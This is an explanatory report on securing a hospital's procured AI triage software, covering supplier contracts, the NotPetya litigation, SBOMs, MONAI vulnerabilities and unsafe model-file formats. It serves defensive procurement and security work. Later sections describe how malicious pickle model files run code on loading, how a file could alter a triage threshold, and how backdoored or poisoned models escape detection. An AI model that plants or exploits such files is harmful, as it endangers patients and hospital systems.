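IEC 81001-5-1 is an international standard for security activities during the life of health software. It covers a supplier's processes, including those for identifying threats, testing code, handling reports of flaws and releasing fixes. A supplier can follow the standard and still ship a flawed product, so the standard complements a penetration test. The FDA lists it among standards that may partly meet its recommendations on security testing.

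A hospital can require the standard in a contract even for software that device law doesn't cover, because the standard applies to health software in general. It is also useful to the buyer because it sorts components by how much responsibility the manufacturer accepts. The manufacturer takes on the security risk for "maintained" software, tells customers about known risks for "supported" software, and considers only the risks known before release for "required" software.

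On the example server, the container is probably maintained software, but Linux and the graphics driver could belong to either of the other categories. If the hospital assumes the supplier patches them, they may go unpatched. The supplier should state in writing which category each layer of the server belongs to.

### Who paid after NotPetya

The lawsuits that followed the 2017 infections at Heritage Valley and Princeton show how much depends on the contract. Heritage Valley sued Nuance for negligence, breach of an implied contract and unjust enrichment. In *Heritage Valley Health System, Inc. v. Nuance Communications, Inc.* (Colville, 2020), the federal judge dismissed all three claims and did not allow the hospital to amend them.

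The VPN originated in a contract that Heritage Valley signed in 2003 with Dictaphone, which Nuance bought in 2006. Colville ruled that any duty to provide a secure connection came from that contract, so the hospital could not sue for negligence, which would have required a duty that Nuance owed to everyone. Heritage Valley had not sued for breach of contract, and the contract's terms would have made that claim difficult. The 90-day warranty against viruses had expired more than 13 years before the attack. The maintenance terms made the hospital responsible for protecting its network from viruses and excluded support for damage from hackers or acts of war. Heritage Valley had paid more than $3.1 million for the product over the years. The judge did not decide whether Nuance had been careful, because at that stage the court had to take the hospital's factual allegations as true.

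Princeton got further. It had a contract with Nuance itself and sued for breach of it as well as for negligence. In March 2020, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia refused to dismiss the case. Nuance relied on several clauses:

- **Excluded losses.** The contract ruled out claims for lost revenue, lost data and indirect damage, with an exception for negligent damage to tangible property. The court accepted that destroyed computers could fall within the exception.
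- **Cap.** Nuance's total liability for a year could not exceed what the hospital had paid it that year. The court left open whether the cap applied.
- **Indemnity.** An addendum on patient data obliged Nuance to reimburse losses from security incidents. Nuance argued that this covered only claims by outsiders, but the court thought it might also cover the hospital's own losses.
- **Force majeure.** This clause excused failures that war, terrorism or government acts made unavoidable. The court wanted more facts before deciding whether it covered NotPetya.

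The ruling found only that the claims were plausible enough to proceed, so it is weak evidence that a hospital would win. Another health system's suit, over a 2020 attack on a software company, failed at the same stage in 2022. Orrick's *District Court dismisses ransomware suit alleging negligence* (2022) reports that an Indiana federal court dismissed it because the health system had not plausibly shown that its expenses were injuries the law compensates. Barclay Damon's *Data Breach Case Highlights Need to Scrutinize IT Contracts* (2020), which discusses the Princeton case, recommends examining the clauses on liability limits, indemnity and force majeure before signing.

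The health department's Office for Civil Rights also began a review of Heritage Valley in October 2017 and announced a $950,000 settlement on 1 July 2024, according to Nixon Peabody's *OCR announces its third enforcement action involving ransomware* (2024). The office alleged failures in how the hospital itself analysed risks to patient data, planned for emergencies and restricted access to authorised users. *HHS Office for Civil Rights Settles HIPAA Security Rule Failures for $950,000* (2024) reports that the settlement also included three years of monitoring. By then the court had dismissed Heritage Valley's suit against Nuance, so the hospital recovered none of its losses through the suit. Government enforcement has since become more common, and a settlement in July 2026 was the office's 21st action over ransomware, according to HHS (2026).

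### The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide

Hospitals don't have to write their requirements from scratch. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) comes from a coalition of US healthcare organisations and suppliers that advises the government. It is voluntary and isn't legal advice. It divides a purchase into seven phases, numbered from 0 to 6:

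| Phase | Main task |
|---|---|
| 0. Justification | Decide whether the problem needs AI and how much harm a failure could do |
| 1. Evaluation | Question the supplier and check its answers with other customers |
| 2. Contract | Agree on data use, updates, security, incidents and liability |
| 3. Implementation | Model the threats, test outside live systems and train staff |
| 4. Monitoring | Watch performance and security, and reassess after changes |
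| 5. Incidents | Contain the problem, restore a known good model and find the cause |
| 6. End of life | Replace or retire the tool, recover the data and remove access |

Phase 0 assigns the tool one of four impact levels, which determine how closely the hospital examines it. At the low level, as with email autocomplete, a failure hardly matters. At the medium level, humans review every output. At the high level, the AI substantially influences important decisions, and errors could affect several patients. At the critical level, the AI may act nearly on its own where lives are at stake, as with an AI-controlled ventilator.

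The example tool is high impact because the guide lists triage systems under high, and the order in which scans are read is itself a clinical decision. There is a case for medium, since a radiologist still reads every scan. The guide's alternative scoring method gives up to three points each for patient harm, influence on decisions, autonomy, data sensitivity and bias. Reasonable scores for the tool are 2, 1, 2, 2 and 1, for a total of 8, which is the top of the medium range. Under the guide, hospitals should use the higher level when the score and the definitions disagree.

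The guide also lists triggers that automatically make a tool critical, including a failure that could cause severe harm or death. Taken literally, this trigger would cover the example tool, since a patient can die while a missed clot waits in the queue. That would contradict the guide's own placement of triage at the high level, so high is the better reading. The hospital can still add a control from the critical level, such as independent validation of the model.

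In July 2026 Health-ISAC, through which health organisations share information about threats, published similar advice, summarised in Healthcare Innovation's *Health-ISAC Report Warns Healthcare Leaders to Strengthen AI Supply Chain Oversight*. Health-ISAC wants suppliers to disclose their models, training data, software dependencies and subcontractors, and it warns against relying on a single assessment at purchase. Its 2026 threat report found that attackers increasingly target suppliers to reach many healthcare organisations at once. Both the guide and the Health-ISAC advice rest on expert judgement, and neither shows that hospitals with longer questionnaires suffer fewer attacks.

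### Ten questions for the supplier

The Health Sector Coordinating Council provides 101 questions: 7 for the hospital, 25 general ones for suppliers and 69 about AI. Many concern cloud services, chatbots or bias. None covers how the supplier signs its updates or how its engineers log in to the hospital's server, although updates and engineers' logins are two of the main routes into an isolated system. The first three questions below cover these topics, and the other seven are adapted from the Council's list.

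1. Which connections does the tool need, and does it keep working if the hospital blocks all others?
2. How do your engineers reach the server, and who opens the connection?
3. How do you sign updates and model files, and how can the hospital check the signature offline?
4. Which models, libraries and services from other organisations does the product contain?
5. Where did the training data come from, and how do you protect it from tampering?
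6. Who last tested the product's security, and can the hospital see the report?
7. How many days do you need to fix a critical flaw, including one in Linux or the graphics driver?
8. How does the hospital return to the previous version, and does that include the old model file?
9. Which events does the server log, and can the hospital read the logs without your help?
10. How soon will you tell the hospital about an intrusion into your own network?

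The first question matters because some software must contact a licence server regularly, and a supplier may forget to mention this until the tool stops working. The tenth question covers the supplier's own office network because Heritage Valley's infection came from there.

Good answers are specific enough for the hospital to test. Poor answers often describe a real security measure that addresses a different problem.

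| Question | Good answer | Poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access (2) | The tunnel stays closed until hospital staff open it for a named engineer and a set time. It reaches only the triage server, and the hospital keeps a record of each session. | The VPN uses strong encryption. (This protects traffic from eavesdroppers, but malware on the supplier's network can use the same tunnel.) |
| Signed updates (3) | The supplier signs the container and each model file with a key that it keeps away from its build system. The hospital receives the public key separately, and the server rejects files that fail the check. | Customers download updates from a secure portal. (This protects the download, but an attacker may have changed the file before it reached the portal.) |
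| Outside components (4) | An SBOM covers the libraries, and a separate list gives each model's publisher, version and hash, including any public model that the supplier started from. | The model is proprietary. (The supplier may own the finished model and still have built it on somebody else's.) |

Even a good answer is unproven, so the hospital should ask the supplier to demonstrate at least the second and third answers before purchase, for example by trying to install an update with one altered byte. The hospital should also put the final answers in an annex to the contract. Otherwise, a clause saying that the signed document is the entire agreement, like the one in Princeton's contract, may leave the answers without legal effect.

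### Contract terms

The guide has 17 sample clauses, and several suit the example tool with little change. Under these clauses, the supplier must send release notes 30 days before a planned update, and the hospital can try the update on a test system, delay it or reject it. The hospital can audit the supplier on 30 days' notice. The supplier must give 12 to 18 months' warning before it ends support. If attackers get into the supplier's systems, an independent tester must confirm that they are gone before the hospital reconnects, and the hospital may keep the tunnel closed until it is satisfied.

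The guide uses 72 hours both as the advance notice for a security patch and as the deadline for delivering an emergency patch, so the contract should state the two separately. The guide's deadline for reporting an incident also varies, from 2 hours for critical incidents to 48 hours. For a supplier with an open tunnel into the hospital, 2 hours is the better choice, since NotPetya spread from Heritage Valley's first infected computer through the network in one morning.

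One sample clause could weaken the isolation by requiring the supplier to monitor the model continuously for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as patients or scanners change. The supplier would need a permanent outgoing connection from the hospital to receive the results. For an isolated server, the monitoring should run locally, and the hospital can send the supplier summary counts during a service session.

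Liability is usually the hardest part to negotiate. If the tool costs $100,000 a year and malware from the supplier causes $2 million in damage, a cap like the one in Princeton's contract would leave the hospital with at least 95% of the loss. The Health Sector Coordinating Council suggests exceptions to the cap for breaches of data security, gross negligence and violations of privacy law. Its sample wording has no exception for patient harm, although the introduction to the same clause warns against capping such damages inappropriately. The wording also doesn't clearly cover malware that enters through the supplier's connection and destroys systems without exposing any records.

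The Nuance cases suggest adding several terms to the contract. The company that operates the connection should be a party to the contract, and any company that buys that operator should take over its duties. Security promises should last as long as the connection does. The liability cap should not apply to malware that arrives through the supplier's tunnel or updates, and the contract should list the recoverable costs, such as rebuilding computers, overtime and diverting patients. The force majeure clause should not excuse the supplier for an attack that reasonable security would have stopped. A small supplier may be unable to pay such a claim, so the contract should also require insurance.

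A small hospital may not have the bargaining power to get all of this. It should at least insist on signed updates, prompt notice of intrusions and a tunnel that stays closed by default. The hospital can partly enforce the last of these itself, because it controls the firewall.

### Software outside these rules

Some clinical AI software is not legally a medical device. Depending on its functions, a program that drafts notes from a conversation may fall outside the definition even though it runs on the same network and handles the same records. Section 524B does not require the supplier to patch such software or produce an SBOM, and no regulator reviews its security before sale. So the contract has to impose all the duties in the table of legal duties, and it can name IEC 81001-5-1 as the standard for development. The council's guide covers these products, so the hospital can still use its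 questions.

The other gap is models without a supplier. The Health Sector Coordinating Council excludes AI applications that a hospital develops itself, as well as research tools that involve neither live systems nor patient data. A model that hospital staff download from a public collection is in a similar position, because there is usually no company to answer questions or sign a contract. Its licence often disclaims all warranties.

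In these cases, the hospital takes on the supplier's work. Its staff have to keep the component list, follow news of vulnerabilities, sign approved versions and decide when to retire the model. In the EU, a hospital that makes a device for its own use must still meet the relevant requirements of Annex I, including those on information security. The hospital can still usefully put the ten questions to its own team. If nobody knows where a downloaded model's training data came from or who last changed its weights, the hospital has to rely on its own checks of the files and the results.

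## Listing the components and matching them to known flaws

If a contract requires a software bill of materials (SBOM) with every update, the hospital receives a file listing hundreds of components. This improves security only if someone compares the list with published flaws and decides which matches matter. Software can do most of the comparing, but the decision is harder because it depends on how the product uses the flawed component, which usually only the supplier knows.

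### How an SBOM is made

A program called a generator produces the list of components. It can read the project files in which developers declare the packages they want, record what the build system puts into the product, or inspect the finished container. Project files often lack exact versions. Inspecting the container finds what came with the base image but can miss libraries compiled into other files. A hospital can run its own container scan, away from the live server, and compare the result with the supplier's list.

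The current baseline is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which CISA published in July with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from 13 other countries. It replaces a 2021 US list of seven fields, which FOSSA gives as supplier name, component name, version, other identifiers, dependency relationship, author and timestamp. The 2026 document adds each component's hash and licence, a signature by the SBOM's author, the tool that made the SBOM, and the stage at which the tool ran. Under the new list, authors should also mark missing information as unknown. The hash is the most useful addition for security, because a malicious package can have the same name and version as a genuine one.

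The 2026 list creates no legal duties, and the FDA's February guidance still refers manufacturers to an October 2021 paper. A hospital that wants the new fields should therefore name the 2026 list in the contract.

The FDA also recommends listing each component's level of support, such as actively maintained, no longer maintained or abandoned, and the date when support ends. After that date, the component's makers are unlikely to fix new flaws, so the supplier has to replace or repair the component. Manufacturers may put this information in a separate addendum, so the hospital should ask for that too.

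### Reading the list

A direct dependency is a component that the supplier's own code uses. An indirect dependency is one that another dependency brings in. This invented extract for the triage tool contains both:

| Component | Version | Needed by | Support | End of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ct-triage | 6.2.0 | (the product itself) | Maintained | December 2029 |
| Python | 3.9.20 | ct-triage | No longer maintained | October 2025 |
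| monai | 1.5.0 | ct-triage | Maintained | Not published |
| torch | 2.6.0 | ct-triage, monai | Maintained | Not published |
| pydicom | 2.4.4 | ct-triage | Maintained | Not published |
| pillow | 10.4.0 | pydicom | Maintained | Not published |
| OpenJPEG | Unknown | pillow | Unknown | Unknown |

Python 3.9 is the obvious problem, since a flaw found in it after October 2025 will stay open until the supplier moves to a newer version. OpenJPEG, which decodes compressed images, deserves as much attention because it may process scans from other hospitals, even though it is three steps removed from the supplier's code. The hospital can't look up OpenJPEG's known flaws without a version number, and the supplier may be unable to update the library directly because Pillow comes with its own copy.

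The extract covers only the container. Linux and the graphics driver need a separate list, which hospital IT can export from the operating system.

### What an AI bill of materials adds

The extract has no entry for the model. An ordinary SBOM can list the model file and its hash, but most of what determines the model's behaviour has no place in the minimum fields. An AI bill of materials should add the following:

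| Entry | Why the hospital needs it |
|---|---|
| Base model | If a publisher withdraws a public model because of tampering, the hospital can find out whether its tool was built on it |
| Fine-tuning history | Each later round of training is another point at which someone could have altered the model |
| Training data | If researchers find that a public dataset was poisoned, the hospital can check whether the supplier used it |
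| Hash of each model file | Staff can confirm that the server runs the model the supplier released |
| Preprocessing code and its version | A change in how the code resizes a scan or scales its brightness can change the score, even with identical weights |

Cesarano and Monperrus explain why such records are hard to complete. A model can descend from several other models and datasets at different organisations, and existing frameworks for certifying how software was built can't represent that ancestry. AI components also have dependencies that nobody declares and no installation tool enforces. The triage model, for example, may work properly only with scans resized in a particular way, but a package manager would install it alongside any version of the resizing code.

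The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the main official guidance, a set of minimum elements for AI software bills of materials (SBOMs), on 12 May 2026. OpenRegTech's *G7 SBOM for AI* lists their seven categories: metadata, system-level properties, models, dataset properties, infrastructure, security properties and key performance indicators. The system category includes data flows and intended uses, according to Digital Watch's *G7 working group advances cybersecurity approach for AI systems*. These elements supplement those of an ordinary SBOM. CISA's minimum elements also apply to AI software but exclude AI-specific additions. The French agency ANSSI expects the G7 document to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026), so a contract should specify which edition applies.

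Most component lists use one of two file formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation or CycloneDX from the security foundation OWASP. SPDX has had dedicated sections for AI models and datasets since version 3.0, released in 2024, and CycloneDX has been able to describe machine-learning models since version 1.5 in 2023. Many tools still write SPDX 2.3, which has no dedicated fields for models, so a hospital should ask for SPDX 3.0, CycloneDX 1.5 or a later version of either, and confirm that its own software can read the file. Even in these formats, a supplier can leave the model fields empty.

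### Finding the flaws in MONAI 1.5.0

The extract lists MONAI version 1.5.0, but vulnerability databases use different names for the library. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-142* (2025), from an open-source vulnerability database, uses the package name "monai", while INCIBE's *CVE-2025-58756* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, uses the product name "medical_open_network_for_ai". A tool that searches for only one name may find nothing in a database that uses the other.

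One match is CVE-2025-58757. When MONAI groups data into batches, a helper function rebuilds certain stored entries as Python objects, and doing so can run code hidden in those entries. The official record, the CVE Program's *MONAI's unsafe use of Pickle deserialization may lead to RCE* (2025), lists every version up to 1.5.0 as affected and says there is no known fixed version. A hospital that relied on this record alone might conclude that no fix existed and accept the risk.

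But a fix does exist. GCVE's *GHSA-P8CM-MM2V-GWJM* (2025), a copy of the GitHub advisory for the same flaw, gives 1.5.1 as the fixed version. The official text describes the situation on 8 September 2025, and the record was last updated the next day. Other databases copied the outdated text. OSV's *CVE-2025-58757* (2025) still listed no fix after a change in July 2026. OSV's separate Python entry lists no fix in its description but a fixed pre-release, 1.5.1rc1, in its data fields, so a person reading the entry and a scanner processing it could reach opposite conclusions.

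MONAI's *What's new in 1.5.1* lists the advisory among its security fixes. Kerfoot (2025), a MONAI developer, removed the flawed function.

Project advisories can be wrong too. In April 2026, a MONAI advisory described a similar flaw in Auto3DSeg, MONAI's tool for automating model training, and gave 1.5.2 as the fixed version. SecureLayer7's *MONAI algo_from_pickle() Unsafe Pickle Deserialization RCE (Incomplete Fix)* reports that the relevant file did not change between July 2024 and the release of 1.5.2 in January 2026. The advisory had cited the fix for a different flaw. MONAI's *What's new in 1.5.2* lists only one security fix, and it isn't for this flaw. Snyk's commercial database was more accurate than the advisory. Its entry, *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting monai package* (2026), recorded in April that there was no fixed version.

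MONAI disabled the dangerous function by default in version 1.6.0, released in June 2026, but Snyk's *monai@1.6.0* listed the new version as vulnerable within a day of its release. The entry may have been outdated, or it may have reflected users' ability to turn the function back on. When sources disagree, the best evidence is the code change, which the supplier's engineers should be able to show the hospital.

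Searching by CVE number alone would also have missed this flaw for months. It had no CVE in April, and *Monai CVE-2025-58757* (2025), from the aggregator vuln.today, dates the CVEs for Auto3DSeg's loading flaws to late September and October.

### Deciding whether a match matters

A flawed function is dangerous only if the product calls it on data that an outsider can influence. For the triage tool, "outsider" includes another hospital that sends a scan, a staff member with access to a shared folder, and anyone who can tamper with an update. The answers below are assumptions about the invented tool, and a real supplier would have to check its own code.

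| Flaw | Fixed in | What to ask | Answer for the example tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batching function (CVE-2025-58757) | 1.5.1 | Can part of an incoming scan end up in an entry that the function rebuilds? | Probably not, because the supplier's code names the entries and copies in only pixels and a few header values |
| Loading of saved models (CVE-2025-58756) | 1.5.1 | Who can replace a model file? | Anyone who can alter an update or write to the server's disk |
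| Download of private model packages (CVE-2026-21851) | 1.5.2 | Does the server download models? | No, but the supplier's build machine might |
| Auto3DSeg | 1.6.0 | Does the product use this tool? | No, but the supplier might use it in training |
| Reader for NumPy files | 1.6.0 | Does the tool read such files from a folder that others can write to? | Yes, if it keeps its temporary files in a shared folder |

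MONAI's release notes for version 1.5.1 list the fixes for the two 2025 flaws, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-58756* (2025) confirms the second. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1678* (2026) describes the download flaw. Isolation protects the hospital's server from the download flaw, but it doesn't protect the supplier's machines. A compromise there could affect every customer.

The NumPy flaw could matter even though the tool receives only DICOM files, because the tool may convert each scan to a NumPy file to save time later. NumPy is the standard Python library for numerical arrays, and its files end in .npy or .npz. According to CraftedSignal (2026), MONAI's standard image loader automatically chooses the flawed reader for both types. If the tool reads converted scans this way, an intruder on another hospital machine could attack the server by replacing one of those files, without sending it a scan.

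The hospital now has to fix, mitigate or accept each flaw. It shouldn't upgrade MONAI inside the supplier's container, because the supplier hasn't tested that combination. Any fix has to come from the supplier. Version 1.5.2 would close the first three flaws in the table. Version 1.6.0 would close all five, but it's a bigger change. According to MONAI's *What's new in 1.6.0*, the release drops support for Python 3.9 and for PyTorch versions before 2.8, so the supplier would have to replace both. The release also corrects errors in image-processing functions, including one that rotates and resizes images. If the tool uses that function, its scores could change, and the supplier would have to repeat its accuracy tests.

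A reasonable plan would be to move to 1.5.2 in the next quarterly update and to a later version after those tests. Until then, the hospital can mitigate the NumPy flaw by moving temporary files to a folder that only the triage container can write to. It can accept the Auto3DSeg flaw once the supplier confirms in writing that the product never uses that tool. The record of each decision should include the name of the person who made it and a review date.

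This will still leave known flaws on the list. Vuln.today lists several new MONAI flaws from September and October 2026 that also affect 1.6.0, including one that runs an attacker's code when MONAI loads a malicious model package. The hospital should repeat the search at least weekly because the databases change daily, even though the supplier's list changes only every quarter.

### What a severity score leaves out

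Most advisories include a CVSS score, which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10 and depends partly on where the attacker has to be. CVE-2025-58757 scores 8.8 on the assumption that someone can attack over a network. Users can adjust a score to their own setting. With the other values unchanged, this score falls to 8.0 if the attacker must be on a neighbouring network and to 7.8 if the attack must happen on the machine itself. All three scores are in the high band, which runs from 7.0 to 8.9.

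Isolation therefore lowers a flaw's CVSS score only a little, and even that reduction can be misleading for a server that automatically receives outside scans from the archive. CVSS normally treats a flaw triggered by opening a malicious file as local, even when the file came from a remote source. Local flaws can still score highly, as with a MONAI flaw that requires local access and that DevGuard scores at 8.6.

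Scores also depend on who assigns them. The April advisory for the Auto3DSeg flaw, as reproduced by Endor Labs, gives a score of 7.6, which is for a network attacker who already has high privileges. The later advisory, reproduced in Kodem's *GHSA-QXQ5-QHX6-94QW*, gives 7.8 for a local attacker with no privileges. The scores are nearly the same, but the two descriptions would lead a hospital to different defences.

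The FDA recommends basing security assessments on how easily someone could exploit a flaw, because past incidents can't give a reliable probability of attack. It also wants manufacturers to design out any flaw in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers already exploit. According to Vuln.today, CVE-2025-58757 isn't in that catalogue, although code demonstrating the attack is public. Its absence from the catalogue supports waiting for the quarterly update to patch the triage tool, provided the supplier confirms that incoming scans can't trigger the flaw.

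### How a supplier rules out a flaw

A supplier can report whether a flaw affects its product in a machine-readable statement called a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange). The statement lists the product, the version, the flaw and one of four statuses: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. A "not affected" status should come with a reason. The standard reasons are that the component is absent, the flawed code is absent, the product never runs that code, an attacker can't control it, or a built-in protection blocks the attack.

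For the triage tool, the statement could read: "ct-triage 6.2.0, CVE-2025-58757, not affected, an attacker can't control the flawed code." The hospital's scanner can then hide that match, which saves a lot of work when a component list produces hundreds of matches.

Suppliers have an incentive to choose "not affected", since it spares them an update. The hospital should ask how they reached that conclusion, at least for the image decoder, the model loader and anything else that handles outside files. If a supplier says the product never runs the flawed function, it should show evidence from the code, such as a search for every call to that function. A statement applies only to the version it names. If version 6.3.0 starts storing scans as NumPy files, a conclusion that was right for 6.2.0 may be wrong for 6.3.0.

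### How accurate the lists are

SBOM generators often make mistakes. *On the Correctness of Metadata-Based SBOM Generation* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested four popular generators on 7,876 open-source projects. The tools produced inconsistent lists, and all four left out dependencies. The projects were not medical products, which suppliers may document more carefully, but those suppliers can use the same kinds of tools.

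There is less evidence on whether SBOMs make hospitals safer. In *Building resilient medical technology supply chains with a software bill of materials*, Carmody, Coravos and colleagues (2021) found few published data on SBOM use in healthcare. Their case for SBOMs rests partly on past incidents, including some in which flaws in JBoss, an open-source component, caused critical outages at several healthcare organisations. In some cases, updates had been available for up to 10 years. An SBOM could have shown those organisations that they had the component, but they would still have had to install the update.

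A hospital can check a sample of its component list in an afternoon by comparing the versions and hashes of ten entries, including the image decoder and the model file, with the files in the container. If two are wrong, the supplier should produce a new list from its build system. The hospital should also pick files in the container and check that they are on the list, because a sample taken from the list can't reveal what the list omits.

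### Flaws that no database contains

Even a perfect list can match only flaws that someone has already reported. On the day attackers uploaded the malicious torchtriton package, an SBOM could have listed it under its expected name, and no database would have contained a warning. A compromised release of a genuine library would also look like a normal entry. Yu and colleagues also showed that attackers can write project files that make SBOM generators omit a package.

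The list becomes useful once someone discovers the attack, but a backdoor in a model is less likely to be discovered. A supplier's model may be unique to its product, so outside researchers may never examine it. An AI bill of materials would list the backdoored file with a correct hash, but the hash cannot be used to tell how the model behaves.

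## Checking model files before they are loaded

In several common formats, loading a model file runs instructions stored inside it, so a malicious file can take control of the triage server before the model has scored a scan.

### How a pickle file runs code

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects. PyTorch uses it for model files, which are usually ZIP archives with a pickle inside. A pickle contains instructions for building an object, and a small interpreter inside Python carries them out during deserialization, the step that turns the stored file back into working objects. As Kellas, Li and colleagues explain in *PickleBall* (2025), the process works roughly like this:

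1. The interpreter reads the instructions in order and keeps its intermediate results on a stack, a pile that it adds to and takes from at the top.
2. Simple instructions put plain values on the stack, such as numbers and text.
3. An import instruction names a Python function, and the interpreter fetches that function from the software installed on the machine.
4. A call instruction takes the function and its inputs from the stack, runs the function and puts the result back.
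5. At the stop instruction, the interpreter returns whatever is on top of the stack as the loaded object.

A legitimate model file needs steps 3 and 4 because loading it calls the PyTorch functions that rebuild its weight arrays. An attacker uses the same two steps to call a function that runs operating-system commands. Ordinary pickle loading doesn't limit which functions a file may call, so no patch can remove the problem without changing how pickle works. A malicious file can also contain a working model, in which case the triage tool would start normally and produce correct flags.

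None of this needs a network, because the instructions are in the file and the functions they call are already on the server. The code runs again at every restart, with the same permissions as the program that loads the model. On the example server, that program can read stored scans and probably the PACS password.

Network isolation limits what malicious code in a model file can do, but it does not stop the code from running. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes two pieces of real malware from Hugging Face, the largest public hub for sharing models. One gave the attacker remote control of the machine, and the other collected information about it and sent it out. Both would have been of little use on a server without outbound internet access, but a model file that deleted scans or raised the threshold for a priority flag would still have worked.

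### What each format gives up

Some file formats store only a model's weights, while others store everything needed to rebuild the model. A weights-only file always depends on code from outside the file to build the network that uses the weights.

| Choice | What the file holds | What loading can run | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pickle | Weights, and often the whole model | Any Python function on the machine | Protection from malicious files |
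| PyTorch weights-only loading | Weights, still in a pickle | A short list of approved functions | Models that need other functions; the network's code must come separately |
| Keras safe mode | The whole model, with its layers described in text | Keras code that builds those layers | Layers that contain their own Python code |
| ONNX | The whole model, as a graph of standard operations | Only the operations that ONNX supports | Models that don't convert, and easy retraining |
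| Safetensors | Weights, after a short header | Nothing from the file | The network's code must come separately |

PyTorch has used weights-only loading by default since version 2.6, the version on the triage tool's component list. A developer can turn it off with one setting, and some do because their models need functions that it blocks. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories (project pages on the hub) that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), weights-only loading would reject at least one model. The hospital can search the Python code in the supplier's container for "weights_only=False" and ask the supplier to justify each result.

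Safetensors is the best choice for the triage tool because the supplier's application already contains the neural network's code. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) describes the format as a simple header followed by data, which prevents a file from running code. Safetensors has also had independent security audits. ONNX is a reasonable alternative, since the hospital only runs the model and never retrains it. Kellas and colleagues note that some ONNX operations could be abused in specific settings, although nobody had observed a real attack.

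Safetensors files, which hold only numbers, give less protection when the model's code comes from the same unknown source as its weights. Some models on public hubs come with a Python script that the loading software runs if the user allows it, and the safetensors format does not protect against that script.

### Why the format is not a guarantee

Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, tested whether software advertised as loading models securely actually does so. They compared five frameworks (Keras, TensorFlow, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost) and five hubs (Hugging Face, Kaggle, PyTorch Hub, TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub). Only Hugging Face documented that it scans models. PyTorch Hub can run code from any public repository a user chooses, with no automatic checks.

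The researchers then studied the source code of Keras safe mode and Skops, a format for scikit-learn models. These were the two options meant to provide both security and a complete model. Both avoid pickle by describing the model in JSON, a plain-text format. The researchers found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, each of which let a model file run arbitrary code.

| Software | Flaw | Repair |
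|---|---|---|
| Keras | A file could present an ordinary Python function as a layer, and Keras ran it (CVE-2025-1550) | Version 3.9 limits imports to trusted modules |
| Keras | A file could use Keras's own internal functions to turn safe mode off (CVE-2025-9906) | Keras accepts fewer kinds of object and blocks several internal functions |
| Keras | Safe mode had no effect on files in the older HDF5 format, and users got no warning (CVE-2025-9905) | Version 3.11.3 applies safe mode to these files |
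| Skops | A file could reach Python's internals through a field that the safety check ignored (CVE-2025-54413) | Version 0.12.0 checks the field and shows it to the user |
| Skops | The safety check covered a different function from the one Skops ran (CVE-2025-54412) | Version 0.12.0 closes the mismatch |
| Skops | While producing a model's documentation, Skops could silently switch to a pickle-based loader (CVE-2025-54886) | Version 0.13.0 asks for the user's permission first |

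Most of these flaws arise because Keras and Skops look up the functions named in the JSON text and call them, much as the pickle interpreter does, even though JSON can't run by itself. Google's security team at first declined to treat the HDF5 problem as a vulnerability, saying that safe mode was not reliable enough to be a security boundary. The team also told the researchers that "models are code". The Keras developers later fixed the problem.

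With Hugging Face's permission, the researchers uploaded their attack files several weeks after the flaws became public. Hugging Face labelled the two files that exploited Skops's loading checks "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the format. It labelled a Keras model with a harmless custom layer "Unsafe".

They also surveyed practitioners. Of the 62 people who completed the survey, 53 had loaded or shared models, and the analysis covers only those 53. They rated their comfort with loading a shared model from 1 to 10:

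| | Keras, safe mode off | Keras, safe mode on | PyTorch, full pickle | PyTorch, weights-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average comfort | 4.5 | 7.8 | 5.9 | 7.0 |
| Worried that the file could run code | 44 (83%) | 8 (15%) | 28 (53%) | 13 (25%) |

Of the 53 respondents, 39 said they would feel more comfortable if the model came from a hub with scanners. The researchers recruited this small sample through social media and direct contacts, so the percentages may not hold for practitioners in general. The effect of safe mode is still striking, because the two Keras examples differed only in that setting. Respondents also trusted safe mode more than weights-only loading, perhaps because of its name.

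Digregorio and colleagues conclude that a file format cannot guarantee safety, because safety depends on what the file contains and how software processes it. Some formats are still riskier than others. The six flaws were in software that rebuilds whole models, and the study didn't test safetensors. A hospital can reasonably prefer a numbers-only format, but it should not accept "we don't use pickle" as a complete answer from a supplier.

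### How common dangerous files are

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second study counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. A product built on a model from 2022 is more likely to contain a pickle file than the 9.3% figure suggests.

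Malicious files are much rarer. Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models uploaded by users to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They found 41 malicious ones, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 there. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, found 23 among 77,974 files from the same hub, or about one in 3,400. Many of these files may have been tests, since Ali and Case describe only two of their 41 as real-world malware. One of the two had been on the hub undetected for three days and downloaded 108 times when they found it.

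Scanners flag far more models than this as unsafe. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 flagged models and found references to 3,757 of them in public code on GitHub. A flagged model is not necessarily malicious, and the one with the most references was a model that Hugging Face uses for its own software tests. Some of the code belonged to projects that publish ready-made software packages, mostly container images, and the triage tool also reaches the hospital as a container image.

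Developers had built 419 new models from 136 of the flagged ones, and scanners had also flagged 43 of the new models. One of the 136 was medalpaca-7b, a medical language model with 32 derivatives. The true number of unsafe derivatives could be higher, because most derivatives in the one family that Nguyen and colleagues describe in detail had never been scanned.

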